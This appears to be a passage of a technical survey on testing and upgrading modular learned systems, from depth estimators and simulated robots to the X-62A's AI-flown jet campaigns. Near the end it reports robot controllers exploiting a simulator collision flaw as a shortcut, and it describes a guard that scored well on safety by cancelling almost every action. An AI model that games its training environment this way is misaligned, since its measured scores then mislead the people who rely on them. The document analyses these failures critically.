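In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on a system that a self-driving car might use. Two side-by-side cameras photograph the road. A neural network compares the two pictures and estimates the disparity at each pixel, which is how far an object shifts between them. Near objects shift more than distant ones, so a fixed formula can turn the disparities into a cloud of points in space. One detector looks for cars in this cloud, and another looks for pedestrians.

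Wu and colleagues trained two versions of the depth estimator, and the second had a lower average disparity error (1.21 instead of 1.28). They then retrained the car detector on the second version's output. The detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that rises with real cars found and falls with false alarms, still dropped from 39.91 to 38.75. They call this a self-defeating improvement, meaning that a model gets better on its own test but at least one model that uses its output gets worse, even after retraining.

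The two versions differed in the error that training minimised, which was the error in distance for the old version and the error in disparity for the new one. Distance equals a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400 (an invented figure), a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and a car 50 metres away has a disparity of 8. A disparity estimate that is too low by 1 puts the near car at 10.3 metres and the far car at 57.1. The error in disparity is the same for both cars, but the error in metres is nearly thirty times larger for the far one.

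Training the old version on distance errors therefore favored accuracy on far objects. The new version was less accurate at long range and more accurate close up. Most cars in the data were fairly far away, so the swap hurt the car detector more than it helped. In contract terms, the new estimator did not refine the old one, because its long-range errors were larger, so the theory did not guarantee that the swap was safe.

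The drop is only about one point, and Wu and colleagues give a single figure for each combination, with no range across training runs. The same drop appeared with both detector designs they tried and both scoring methods, but all four comparisons rely on the same two depth estimators. The experiment shows that a self-defeating improvement can happen in a realistic system, but not how often. Wu and colleagues note that improving one model often helps the models that use it.

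### Where the loss comes from

To explain such cases, Wu and colleagues compare a detector with the best one that anybody could possibly build, and split the shortfall into three parts:

shortfall = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error.

- **Upstream error** is the loss that would remain even with the ideal detector for this depth estimator. It arises because the estimator's output lacks something the detector needs.
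- **Approximation error** is the extra loss that arises because the detector's design cannot represent that ideal detector. A design that can only separate cars from background with a straight line has this problem if the true boundary is curved.
- **Estimation error** is the extra loss that arises because training found a worse detector than the design allows, usually for lack of examples.

A new depth estimator can score better on its own test while any of these three grows. For the car detector, Wu and colleagues think the upstream error grew, since the new output was less accurate at the distances that mattered.

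The pedestrian results need a different explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth estimator was more accurate. One detector design's score still fell from 34.4 to 27.6, a much larger loss than the car detector's. The other design's score stayed level under one scoring method and fell by about 2 points under the other.

Both designs had trained on pedestrians at every distance, including distant ones whose outlines the new estimator had made noisier. Wu and colleagues suspected that these noisy examples made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like, even close up. When they retrained the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new estimator now helped both designs, raising one from 30.5 to 34.2 and the other from 44.1 to 46.1. The estimator had already been providing better depth information, but the detectors had not been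 using it.

After this repair, the first design scored 34.2, no higher than the 34.4 it started with, when it used the old estimator and the full training data. A team that followed this path would have changed two components without improving the score, and its detector would never have trained on distant pedestrians.

### Errors that cancel

Entanglement is easiest to see when two faults cancel each other out. Suppose the camera model overestimates distances by 2 metres, and an engineer has tuned the controller to brake 2 metres early. The car stops in the right place. If the team corrects only the camera model, the car brakes too soon until the team retunes the controller.

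A second invented example shows that retraining does not always help. Two detectors process the same ten scenes: five with a car ahead, two with a dark shadow, two with a road sign and one with an empty road. The vehicle carrying them brakes only if both detectors report a car.

| | Cars (5) | Shadows (2) | Signs (2) | Empty road (1) | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old detector A | Car | Car | No car | No car | 8 of 10 |
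| Detector B | Car | No car | Car | No car | 8 of 10 |
| Braking with old A and B | Brakes | Does not brake | Does not brake | Does not brake | 10 of 10 |
| New detector A | Car | No car | Car for one sign | No car | 9 of 10 |
| Braking with new A and B | Brakes | Does not brake | Brakes for one sign | Does not brake | 9 of 10 |

The new detector A makes fewer mistakes than the old one, but its one remaining mistake, labeling a sign as a car, is one that B also makes. The braking rule now receives "car" from both detectors for that sign, just as it does for a real car. Retraining the rule cannot make it distinguish the two, because its inputs are identical in both cases.

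Wu and colleagues call this loss the upstream compatibility error. It arises because the best version of A depends on which B the system contains. The braking car's median filter creates the same dependence. A camera model that makes few errors, all in snow when the laser also fails, could be worse for the car than one that makes more errors, mainly at dusk.

### Simulating a repair by hand

Before improving a component, a team would like to know whether the whole system would benefit. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to find out. It studies a program that captions photographs in three steps. One model lists words for what the picture shows, a second composes sentences from those words, and a third picks the best sentence.

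The researchers asked people to do the work of a repaired component, for example by correcting the list of words. They ran the rest of the program on the corrected list and measured how much the captions improved. Developers can use this method to estimate how much a repair would help before building it, and to choose which of several repairs to attempt first.

A person standing in for a retrained model, though, will usually produce better output than the model would, and will make different mistakes. Wu and colleagues also gave the car detector the true depth of every point, which raised its average precision from 39.91 to 68.06. Based on that simulated repair, the team would have chosen to work on the depth estimator, but the improvement they actually made to it lowered the car detector's score. A perfect stand-in measures how much a team could eventually gain, but partial progress towards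 it can still make the system worse.

### Swapping a robot's modules

Three papers from 2026 report the most direct swap experiments. All three come from one research group and use simulated robots, so they do not independently confirm one another.

In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a two-armed robot that has to put a peg into a hole. Four learned modules, labelled reach, grasp, lift and place, take turns controlling it. They trained four versions of each module, changing only the random seed, and then swapped versions in and out. They also let each of the 16 modules control the robot alone for 100 attempts. One reach module succeeded in 88% of its attempts, while none of the other 15 modules exceeded 32%.

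The robot's success depended mostly on whether it used the strong reach module, so "changing anything changes everything" was an exaggeration for this robot. In one comparison, the researchers mixed modules from a weak set with modules from the set that contained the strong reach module. Mixes with the strong reach module succeeded in 70.5% of attempts on average, and the other mixes in 18.1%. Average success varied by 62 percentage points between versions of the reach module, but by at most 16 points between versions of the grasp, lift or place module.

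Averaging over all the swaps would have hidden this result, because the average effect of swapping reach modules was close to zero. Adding the strong module to a weak set helped about as much as removing it from its own set hurt.

A module's position in the sequence also mattered. On a second task, opening a door, a grasp module that succeeded in 73% of attempts on its own raised one failing set's success rate from 0% to 83%, but a place module that succeeded in 80% of attempts on its own left it at 0%, because the robot had already failed by the time that module took over.

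### A cheap test for updates

Qin and colleagues then asked whether a team could skip most of the retesting after an update. They considered 48 possible updates to the peg robot, each replacing one module with another version. For each update, they counted the new version as worse unless the whole robot's success rate over 100 attempts had gone up. By this standard, 24 of the 48 updates were bad. They compared three rules for deciding which to accept:

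| Rule | Agreement with the right answer | Bad updates accepted, of 24 | Full tests needed, of 48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test only the module alone | 75% | 11 | 0 |
| Retest the whole robot | 75% | 12 | 48 |
| Trust the module test if the two versions differ by at least 10 points, otherwise retest the robot | 81.25% | 9 | 24 |

Full retesting accepted half of the bad updates because all three rules tolerated a loss of up to 5 points, while an update counted as bad if it caused any loss or even a tie. The right answers came from the same 100 attempts as full retesting, and the two disagreed only on updates within that tolerance, so full retesting's 75% is largely a product of the scoring.

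The size of the missed losses is more informative. The published counts imply that the mixed rule, like full retesting, never accepted a loss beyond the tolerance, while testing the module alone accepted three. For a team that can accept small losses, the mixed rule therefore did as well as full retesting with half the testing. Qin and colleagues also tried a fairer comparison, making decisions on half of the attempts and judging them on the other half, and found no rule consistently ahead. In an earlier run with 30 attempts per test, however, full retesting scored 87.5% and the module test 64.6%, so the result depends on how finely the researchers measured success.

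The module test requires no further attempts per decision only because the researchers had already tested every module once. A new module needs its own 100 attempts. The test saves the most attempts when many systems use the same module.

Wu and colleagues' depth estimator improved on its own test but made the system worse. The robot results don't contradict this, because each robot module was tested on the whole robot's task, getting the peg into the hole. The depth estimator was tested on disparity, which was only loosely related to what the car detector needed.

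A module labelled "reach" should not be able to pass the whole robot's test. Another of the group's papers, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), offers a likely explanation. When the group read their own robot system's code, they found that its documentation was wrong. Each of the four modules had trained on the entire task rather than specialising in one part, and during tests a timer passed control from one to the next every 62 steps. The swap experiment used the same task and seeds and also ended its reach phase at 62 steps, and its paper names the same code repository. The modules in that experiment had therefore probably trained on the entire task too, although neither paper says so.

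The braking car's team can learn only so much from the swap experiment. Its four generalists take turns, and each can do the whole task alone. The car's camera model, filter and controller each do only part of the car's task, so the team can't test the camera model on the whole task without connecting it to the other parts.

### Staged upgrades against immediate ones

Most teams have one version in use and one new candidate, and have to decide how to introduce it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, compared three policies for a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. The first policy never upgrades, and the second installs every new version immediately. The third sends each new version through a series of stages:

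1. A program checks that the rest of the system can still call the new version, that existing safety rules cover everything it may do, that its behaviour has not become erratic, and that the system can recover if it fails.
2. The new version runs in isolation, on normal tasks and on tasks with added noise and delays.
3. It runs in shadow mode alongside the current version.
4. It takes control under continuous monitoring, and the system returns to the old version if performance drifts.

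Some of the candidates were genuine improvements. The researchers had built faults into the others. After six rounds of upgrades, the averages over 15 runs were as follows:

| | Never upgrade | Upgrade immediately | Upgrade in stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Violations of safety rules | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

Staging prevented every unsafe activation but lost much of the benefit of upgrading. Immediate upgrades raised success by 7.4 points over never upgrading, while staged upgrades raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. Qin and colleagues nevertheless write that staging preserved most of the benefit. Success rates varied so much between runs that chance could explain the gap between staged and immediate upgrades (p = 0.094), but the differences in unsafe activations and rule violations were statistically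 significant.

The 60% figure probably reflects the experiment's design more than real upgrades. The experiment used eight faulty versions and six good ones for each of the arm's three skills, so 57% of the candidates were faulty, and a policy that installs everything installs those too. Immediate upgrades would look much safer for a team whose new versions are rarely faulty.

### Which stage caught the faults

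In a separate test of the first stage, the automatic check blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions and none of the 18 good ones. It blocked every version that changed its interface, required wider permissions or behaved clearly worse. The six it missed contained one of two borderline faults, each tested in all three skills. One fault raised the rate of anomalies by 0.04, just under the check's limit of 0.05. The other slightly weakened the system's ability to recover. Later stages caught both faults.

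Shadow running produced 40% of the detections made before activation, and tests in isolation produced the rest. Only shadow running found versions that kept retrying their task because of realistic input delays, and it found every such case. It also found many additional cases of behaviour that nearly broke the safety rules. Two controllers cannot move one arm at the same time, so the shadow version has to act in a parallel simulation. The inputs that stood in for live ones in this experiment were also simulated, so the 40% figure can't be applied to shadow running in live services.

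Qin and colleagues also estimated the effect of removing stages. Unsafe activations would rise from 0% to 6.2% without shadow running, to 10.4% without monitoring after activation, and to 16.7% with only the interface and permission checks. They calculated these figures from records of the full process. They repeated the experiment for only two of the variants, and the results were within 2 points of the estimates.

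The main weakness is that the researchers designed each fault to violate one of the four properties that the first stage checks, so the check may perform worse on unplanned faults. They acknowledge this and say the next step is to use faults from real training. The detection rate was also exactly 75% for every random seed, which suggests that varying the seed added little information beyond the eight fixed faults.

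The paper also has two inconsistencies. Its description of the method mentions five random seeds, which most of the tests use, but the main comparison uses 15. In another test, the staged process stopped every faulty version at three levels of strictness, yet the paper reports a "false accept rate" of 54% to 64%. The paper defines that rate as counting faulty versions that the process let through, so the two results contradict each other. It also explains that the rate rises because stricter settings reject more versions, including good ones. If the rate actually counts good versions rejected, the process rejected more than half of the useful upgrades in that test.

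### Checking before release or rolling back afterwards

A team can test a new version before release, or release it and roll it back if something goes wrong. Qin and colleagues compared these two methods on the peg robot. In each of four training runs, they damaged three new versions by adding random noise to the parameters, for 12 in total.

The first method, a release gate, tests the old and new versions for 30 attempts each and accepts the new one if its average reward is no more than 10% lower. Reward is a continuous score for progress, which reveals damage sooner than counting successes does. The second method releases every version and restores the previous one if reward falls more than 15% below its recent median. The third releases every version and never restores an earlier one.

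| Method | Damaged versions stopped or reversed | Average loss of reward when a damaged version arrived | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release gate | 12 of 12 | None | Rejected 22.5% of undamaged versions; 60 extra attempts per version |
| Rollback | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | No unnecessary rollbacks |
| Neither | 0 of 12 | 14.5% | None |

The gate's perfect record on damaged versions was almost inevitable, as Qin and colleagues point out, because they chose enough noise to push those versions well past the 10% limit. Its rejections of undamaged versions are more useful as a result. The gate rejected none of them in two runs, and 40% and 50% in the other two. Some of the rejected versions may have been worse than their predecessors, since ordinary training can also go wrong, but the researchers had no independent way to tell.

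The rollback method's three misses all happened in one run, where the damaged versions reduced reward by 6% to 13%, too little to trigger a rollback. In further tests, the trigger never fired at the lower noise levels because the damage reduced reward by less than 15%. A rollback rule doesn't respond to losses below its threshold, so a slow decline could continue for a long time without triggering it.

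Rollback also happens only after the robot has performed badly. A simulated robot loses some reward, but a car that brakes too late may hit someone before anyone can restore the old version. Qin and colleagues therefore recommend using a gate first, then rollback for the faults it misses.

The same paper shows that a safety score can be misleading. The group had built a runtime guard that removed at least 98% of rule violations on five of six tasks. It did so by cancelling about 98% or more of the robot's actions, because a forbidden zone covered the middle of the work area. The original evaluation had recorded violations but not whether the robot finished its task. A staged upgrade process that rejected every new version would also have no unsafe activations, so the small gain in task success matters as much as the absence of unsafe activations.

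### Training everything together

All these experiments keep the boundaries between components fixed. Some researchers think the boundaries are the problem, because a fixed interface discards information. If the camera model outputs "30 metres", the controller receives no signal that the car ahead has its brake lights on. In Wu and colleagues' terms this is upstream error, and no controller can recover the missing information.

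The alternative is to train the parts jointly, so that the controller's mistakes also adjust the camera model. The link between them can then carry information about brake lights without any engineer having specified it. Hu, Yang and colleagues built a well-known driving system this way in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). The parts that track vehicles, draw a map, predict movements and plan a route exchange learned vectors instead of fixed measurements. On recorded drives, the system's planned routes led to fewer collisions than those of earlier camera-based systems.

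Recorded drives are a poor test of this idea. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), Li, Yu and colleagues found that a simple network using only the car's own speed and motion could plan about as well on the same data as systems that use cameras. A high score on those drives is therefore weak evidence of how well a system uses what it sees. The test is also open-loop, meaning that the system's plans don't affect the recorded drive.

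Qin and colleagues made a more recent comparison, in a closed loop, using the peg robot. Their four modules at first seemed far better than a single learned controller, with success rates of 55.6% and 13.3%, but the modules had received ten times as much training. When the group gave a single controller the same total amount of training, it reached 95.0% at its best, and the four modules reached 3.3%.

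The modules got the peg fully into the hole in 28% of attempts, but the timer then gave control to another module, which usually undid the insertion. The researchers changed one rule so that a module that had succeeded kept control until the end, and success in the final versions rose from 3.3% to 26.7%. Part of the gap therefore came from the interface, which lacked a clause specifying when a module may hand over control. Because the modules were generalists, the experiment does not show that one controller beats a team of real specialists, and Qin and colleagues do not claim that it does.

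Wu and colleagues defend modular design on practical grounds, listing several reasons why companies often cannot train everything together. An outside supplier may own one of the models, some models need updates every few hours while others take far too long to retrain, and one model may serve hundreds of others. Joint training also cannot satisfy every component's requirements if they conflict. In their own system, the car detector needed accurate depth at long range, while the pedestrian test rewarded accuracy at close range.

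Qin and colleagues add that even a single large model receives new versions. A team can treat the whole model as one component and check its inputs and outputs, permissions, behaviour and recovery before release. They also expect many robots to combine a large general model with specialised modules. Such robots would need checks at both levels.

With this answer, the team can still release the system in stages but can't replace one part alone. If the braking car's camera model and controller share a learned code, a new camera model may use the code differently, and the old controller would then misread it. The team would have to retrain and retest both. They could still put a Simplex guard around the combined model, but the guard would need its own distance measurement in metres, so at least one fixed interface would remain.

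## Test campaigns that replace simulated parts with real ones

The robots in the swap experiments were simulated, as were nearly all the machines in the computed case studies. A simulation includes only the effects its builders thought of, so a component can pass every simulated test and still fail on a real machine because the processor is too slow or a valve sticks. Engineers look for these faults by replacing simulated parts with real ones, a few at a time, and repeating the tests after each replacement.

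### How a hardware-in-the-loop rig works

The first part to become real is usually the computer. For the braking car, the team puts the control computer on a bench and wires it to a second computer, the rig, which simulates everything else. The two then go through this cycle, perhaps a thousand times a second:

1. The rig calculates the current speeds and positions from a mathematical model of the car, its brakes and the vehicle ahead.
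2. It converts them into the electrical signals that real sensors would produce.
3. The control computer reads those signals through its normal sockets, runs its software and sends out a brake command.
4. The rig measures the command and feeds it into the model, which calculates how the car moves over the next thousandth of a second.

The control computer runs at its normal speed, so the rig has to keep up. If the rig takes 1.2 milliseconds to calculate each one-millisecond step, it will be 2 seconds behind after 10 seconds of simulated driving. Engineers therefore simplify the model until every step finishes in time. A rig often has more realistic timing than a pure software simulation but less realistic physics. It also lets the team cut a sensor wire repeatedly at simulated motorway speed without hurting anyone.

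Wheel-speed sensors are much easier to imitate than radar. A wheel-speed sensor sends a pulse whenever a tooth on a metal ring passes it. If the ring has 48 teeth and the wheel is 2 metres around, a car at 20 metres per second produces 480 pulses per second, and the rig only has to generate pulses at that rate. A fake radar echo needs much more precise timing. The echo from a car 30 metres ahead returns after 0.2 microseconds, and an error of 0.007 microseconds makes the car appear about a metre closer or farther away.

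A colour camera with 2 million pixels and 30 images per second produces about 180 megabytes per second before compression, and the rig has to generate all of it in step with the car's movement. The main difficulty is that nobody knows which details of a street the camera model relies on, whereas engineers know exactly what a pulse from a wheel sensor looks like. A failure on generated images may therefore come from a flaw in the images, and a model that passes may still fail on real ones. The team can put a screen in front of the camera, which tests the lens but can't match the brightness of a low sun. They can also send images straight into the camera's cable, but that doesn't test the effect of a dirty lens.

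Each replacement can reveal new kinds of fault. The examples below are invented.

| Part that becomes real | What can newly go wrong | Example in the braking car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control computer | Timing, memory and computing limits | The camera model needs 40 milliseconds per image on a workstation and 200 on the car's computer. |
| Sensors | Noise, missing readings, and saturation, where a device at its limit stops responding to larger inputs | Low sun turns a third of the image pure white. |
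| Brakes | Delay and saturation | The controller asks for 8 metres per second squared, and the brakes deliver 6. |
| Other road users | Behaviour that nobody scripted | The driver ahead brakes, changes her mind and speeds up again. |

Testing on a rig cannot reveal faults in a part that the rig leaves out. The makers of the Ariane 5 rocket simulated its inertial unit in their closed-loop tests instead of including the real one, and the tests missed a fault in the unit.

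### The X-62A

The US Air Force has taken learned controllers through this kind of sequence on a fighter jet. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Since 2022, programs called AI agents have flown it in the pilot's place. Many of them learned by trial and reward in simulation.

| Step | What was real | What was simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
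| Simulated dogfights, August 2020 | The human pilot in the final match | Both aircraft, their weapons and the air |
| First flights, December 2022 | The jet, its computers and the air | Opponents and weapons |
| Dogfights, September 2023 | The same, and an F-16 with a human pilot as opponent | Weapons |
| Missile evasion, autumn 2025 | The jet, its computers and the air | The missile and the warning of it |
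| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | The jet, a T-38 jet as target, and the infrared sensor that tracked it | No target data |

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the first three steps as part of its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. It began with a contest in which eight teams' agents fought one another in simulated F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), one team's account of the contest, describes an agent that switched between several learned controllers, each specialised for one part of a fight. In the final round the winning agent beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the university laboratory that built the simulator.

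That result was weak evidence of how the agent would behave in a real jet. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agent's developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. An agent that ignores those rules can try manoeuvres that a real opponent could not allow.

### The safety limits and the safety pilot

Before an agent could fly the X-62A, the Air Force needed a safeguard against the agent's mistakes, and the jet already had one. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The pilot can also disconnect the controller at any time. The Air Force upgraded the jet's computers in 2022 but left the safety trips unchanged.

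This is close to the Simplex architecture, with a human as part of the fallback. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* explains that the test software runs alongside the original flight computer without replacing it. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven robots", but he rated every test as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

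The safety system also removed a test stage. DARPA had planned to test the agents on smaller aircraft before trying a full-sized jet. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme's manager says that the X-62A let the team skip that stage and save at least a year. So engineers who trust a guard can skip a stage meant to show that the component is safe enough to try, but they lose whatever else they would have learned from it.

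### A real jet with simulated opponents

The agents still had to pass through software simulation and a hardware-in-the-loop stage before each flight campaign. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, gives some of the criteria. An agent had to win more than 90% of the simulated fights it started with an advantage and lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. The testers would stop a live fight if the jet went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

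The first flights took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights, shared between ACE and its own programme for longer-range combat. The jet was now entirely real, but its opponents existed only in software. DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations.

Shield AI describes one such difference from its early test flights. Its agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gun shot, which made the live engagements difficult. Nobody had corrected this behavior while the agent trained on millions of simulated fights a day. Pilots suggested a rule that limits closing speed based on distance to the opponent. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and Shield AI says the next flights were safer and more precise.

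The team could make such corrections quickly because the safety trips did not depend on the agent. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update agents with flight data and fly them again within hours. The Air Force Test Center's *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* reports a shortest turnaround of 14 hours.

### A real opponent

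In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these flights the first such tests in the air. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and ended with the two jets flying nose to nose. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they were a little over a second apart.

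In the 2023 dogfights, the agent flew against a real opponent but did not have to detect it. The test pilot Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent received the opponent's state as data, in fewer than 100 numbers. A fighter's own sensors might deliver megabits per second, and they can lose a target or report one that isn't there. The dogfights therefore tested the agent's decisions against unscripted human flying, and left its perception to be tested later.

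Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. The aircraft can also disconnect an agent by itself, but Kohler doesn't say how many times this happened. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) noted that the Pentagon did not say who had won.

ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, not all of them against a human pilot. If all 21 had tested the same software without a failure, the formula for clean runs would rule out only failure rates above about 13% per flight. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so they tested a series of versions and cannot support a reliability figure for any one of them.

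Public accounts do not always agree on which parts of a test were real. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, flew in the front seat while agents controlled the jet. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that the agents responded to "a simulated threat" and that neither occupant touched the controls. Shield AI describes the opponent as a piloted F-16. Both accounts can be right if the F-16 was acting as the enemy, but the difference matters for knowing which parts the flight tested.

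### What the simplified model left out

The most detailed published results from the X-62A come from the guard that Singletary and colleagues tested in September 2024 with a human pilot flying. They limited the commanded g-force to between 0.2 and 4 g. In their mathematical model, the aircraft approaches each commanded value smoothly without passing it, so limiting the command also limits the force. The real aircraft overshot by fractions of a g because its control surfaces respond in a more complicated way than in the model.

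Their model also treated the jet as a single point, ignored wind and left out changes in airspeed. In some of the tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding further limits to prevent this. Neither problem endangered the aircraft, but simulated flights with that model could not have revealed either one because the model could not represent them.

### Simulated missiles

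The next campaign, Have Remy, took place in autumn 2025 and became public in February 2026. Lockheed Martin, which developed the agents with students of the Test Pilot School, wanted to know whether agents trained in deliberately simplified simulations could fly a real jet. The training varied the simulated conditions at random, on the theory that an agent that can handle many slightly wrong versions of an aircraft should also be able to handle the real one.

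Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents and moved the best of them from crude simulators to more accurate ones. In the last simulator, the students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about half a dozen live flights. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". They took back the controls when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the jet exceeded a safety limit.

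Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reported that the missile and the warning of its approach were both simulated, so the tests covered the escape but not the detection. Most of the manoeuvres were expected. Once, however, to turn left, an agent rolled the jet to the right and pushed the nose down, which made the crew float out of their seats. This is a reasonably efficient way to turn left, but few pilots would choose it. A simulator can calculate the negative g-force of such a turn, but flying it with a crew on board shows that they can't work during it.

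Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and "robust" transfer from simulation to flight. In Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, the company adds that the agents pulled just under 6 g, at the aircraft's limit, and that the pilots did not have to intervene. Participants told Aerospace America that they were not trying to avoid every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios. That is reasonable, but it does not quantify how robust the transfer was. Lockheed Martin also tried out algorithms that measure how closely an agent's real flying matches its simulated flying. Their results would show this directly, but the company's announcement does not include them.

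### A real sensor

In the HAVE HEAT campaign in April 2026, the X-62A finally flew on data from its own sensor, an infrared pod that tracks aircraft by their heat. The pod followed a real T-38 training jet and passed its data to an agent, which steered the X-62A into position to intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Kohler's account for the Air Force, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms that agents intercepted an airborne target using live infrared data but gives no number.

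Earlier campaigns used simulated target data because engineers try to study one problem at a time, and real sensor data is noisy, ambiguous and incomplete, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. By 2026, engineers already knew that agents could control the jet, so the sensor was the main new source of trouble.

The task also changed to an interception, which is simpler than a dogfight, and the agents were new. The pod did the tracking, so the agent received data about a target instead of having to find one in a raw image. That leaves a fixed interface between perception and control, as in the braking car. HAVE HEAT therefore tested how an agent performs with an imperfect track more than how well a learned model detects targets.

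Lockheed Martin doesn't say how many interceptions the agents attempted. If they attempted 27 and all succeeded, that would rule out a failure rate above about 10%, but only for one kind of target in that April's weather. For the next replacement, the Air Force intends to add a radar and further sensors (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*).

### What the campaigns are evidence for

The X-62A flights show that a team can take a learned controller from simulation to a real fighter in stages without losing the aircraft. Nobody had shown this before December 2022. The staged tests also exposed faults, such as an agent that closed in too fast and g-forces above the limit. Such reports come from the builders, but they are fairly credible because builders have no reason to invent faults in their own products.

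The flights are much weaker evidence that staging was necessary, or that one order of stages is better than another. Nobody flew a second group of agents that had skipped the hardware-in-the-loop rig, and nobody is likely to. Qin and colleagues had such a comparison in their upgrade experiment, but only with a simulated arm and faults they designed themselves. I know of no campaign so far that has had both a comparison group and a real machine.

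Reports of success need more caution because they come from the Air Force, DARPA and the companies that hope to sell the software, mostly as announcements, and they rarely state how many attempts failed. The method is also expensive. According to Search, ACE took tens of millions of dollars, years of work and hundreds of specialists, for one aircraft that only they knew how to operate.

### Common interfaces for different agents

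ACE came close to a test of replaceable components. In December 2022, four organisations flew their own agents on the same jet. The Air Force Research Laboratory says engineers switched between the two programmes' software in minutes, and pilots sometimes completed tests for both within hours. They could do this because every ACE agent connected to the aircraft through the same software layer, which Johns Hopkins APL wrote. The layer also supplied the simulated weapons and applied the training rules, so these stayed the same whichever agent was flying.

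The Air Force wants the same flexibility for the uncrewed fighters it plans to buy in large numbers. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a common interface between the mission software, which decides what the aircraft should do, and the aircraft itself. This lets the government buy the two from different companies. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that Collins Aerospace's mission software was running on General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Shield AI's on Anduril's YFQ-44A.

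A shared interface of this kind covers data types, units and timing, which are the first levels of a contract. It ensures that a new agent can read the altitude and that the aircraft can carry out its commands, but the agent may still turn more sharply than the old one or keep a different distance from its wingman. On the X-62A, the safety trips and the pilot guarded against such differences in behaviour. An uncrewed fighter has no safety pilot on board, so its makers need either a stronger automatic guard or a contract that also limits behaviour.

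### Measuring the simulation gap

None of the X-62A announcements gives a figure for the simulation gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the real world. Researchers have measured the gap on cheaper machines, where they can run the same test in both.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a self-driving car in simulation and then on a track in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They simulated many versions of a scene in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, then repeated some of the safe and unsafe cases on the track with a dummy as the pedestrian. About six in ten of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than nine in ten of the safe cases were also safe there.

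That is a good result for choosing what to test on the track. A random sample of crossings would have contained far fewer dangerous ones, so the simulator saved the team much track time. The result is much weaker as evidence of safety. If even one in twenty cases that look safe in simulation is dangerous in reality, simulated tests alone cannot support the 99.9% that each part of a ten-part system needs. The team also ran few track tests, which covered only one car and one kind of scene.

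A team with several versions of a component also needs to know whether the version that does best in simulation will do best in reality. Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), using nine learned controllers that steer a small wheeled robot to a given point. They scanned a laboratory to build a virtual copy, ran all nine controllers in both places, and calculated the correlation between the simulated and real success rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated rates predict the real ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that they don't help predict them.

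The correlation was 0.18, mainly because of a flaw in how the simulator handled collisions. When a simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall instead of stopping, and the controllers had learned to use this as a shortcut. A real robot that hits a wall gets stuck. The best simulated scores therefore partly reflected how well the controllers exploited the flaw.

After the researchers tuned the simulator's settings, without changing the robot, the correlation rose to 0.84. The simulated rankings, which had been nearly useless, became fairly reliable. At that level of correlation, a large difference between two versions in simulation will usually appear on the robot too, but a small one may reverse.

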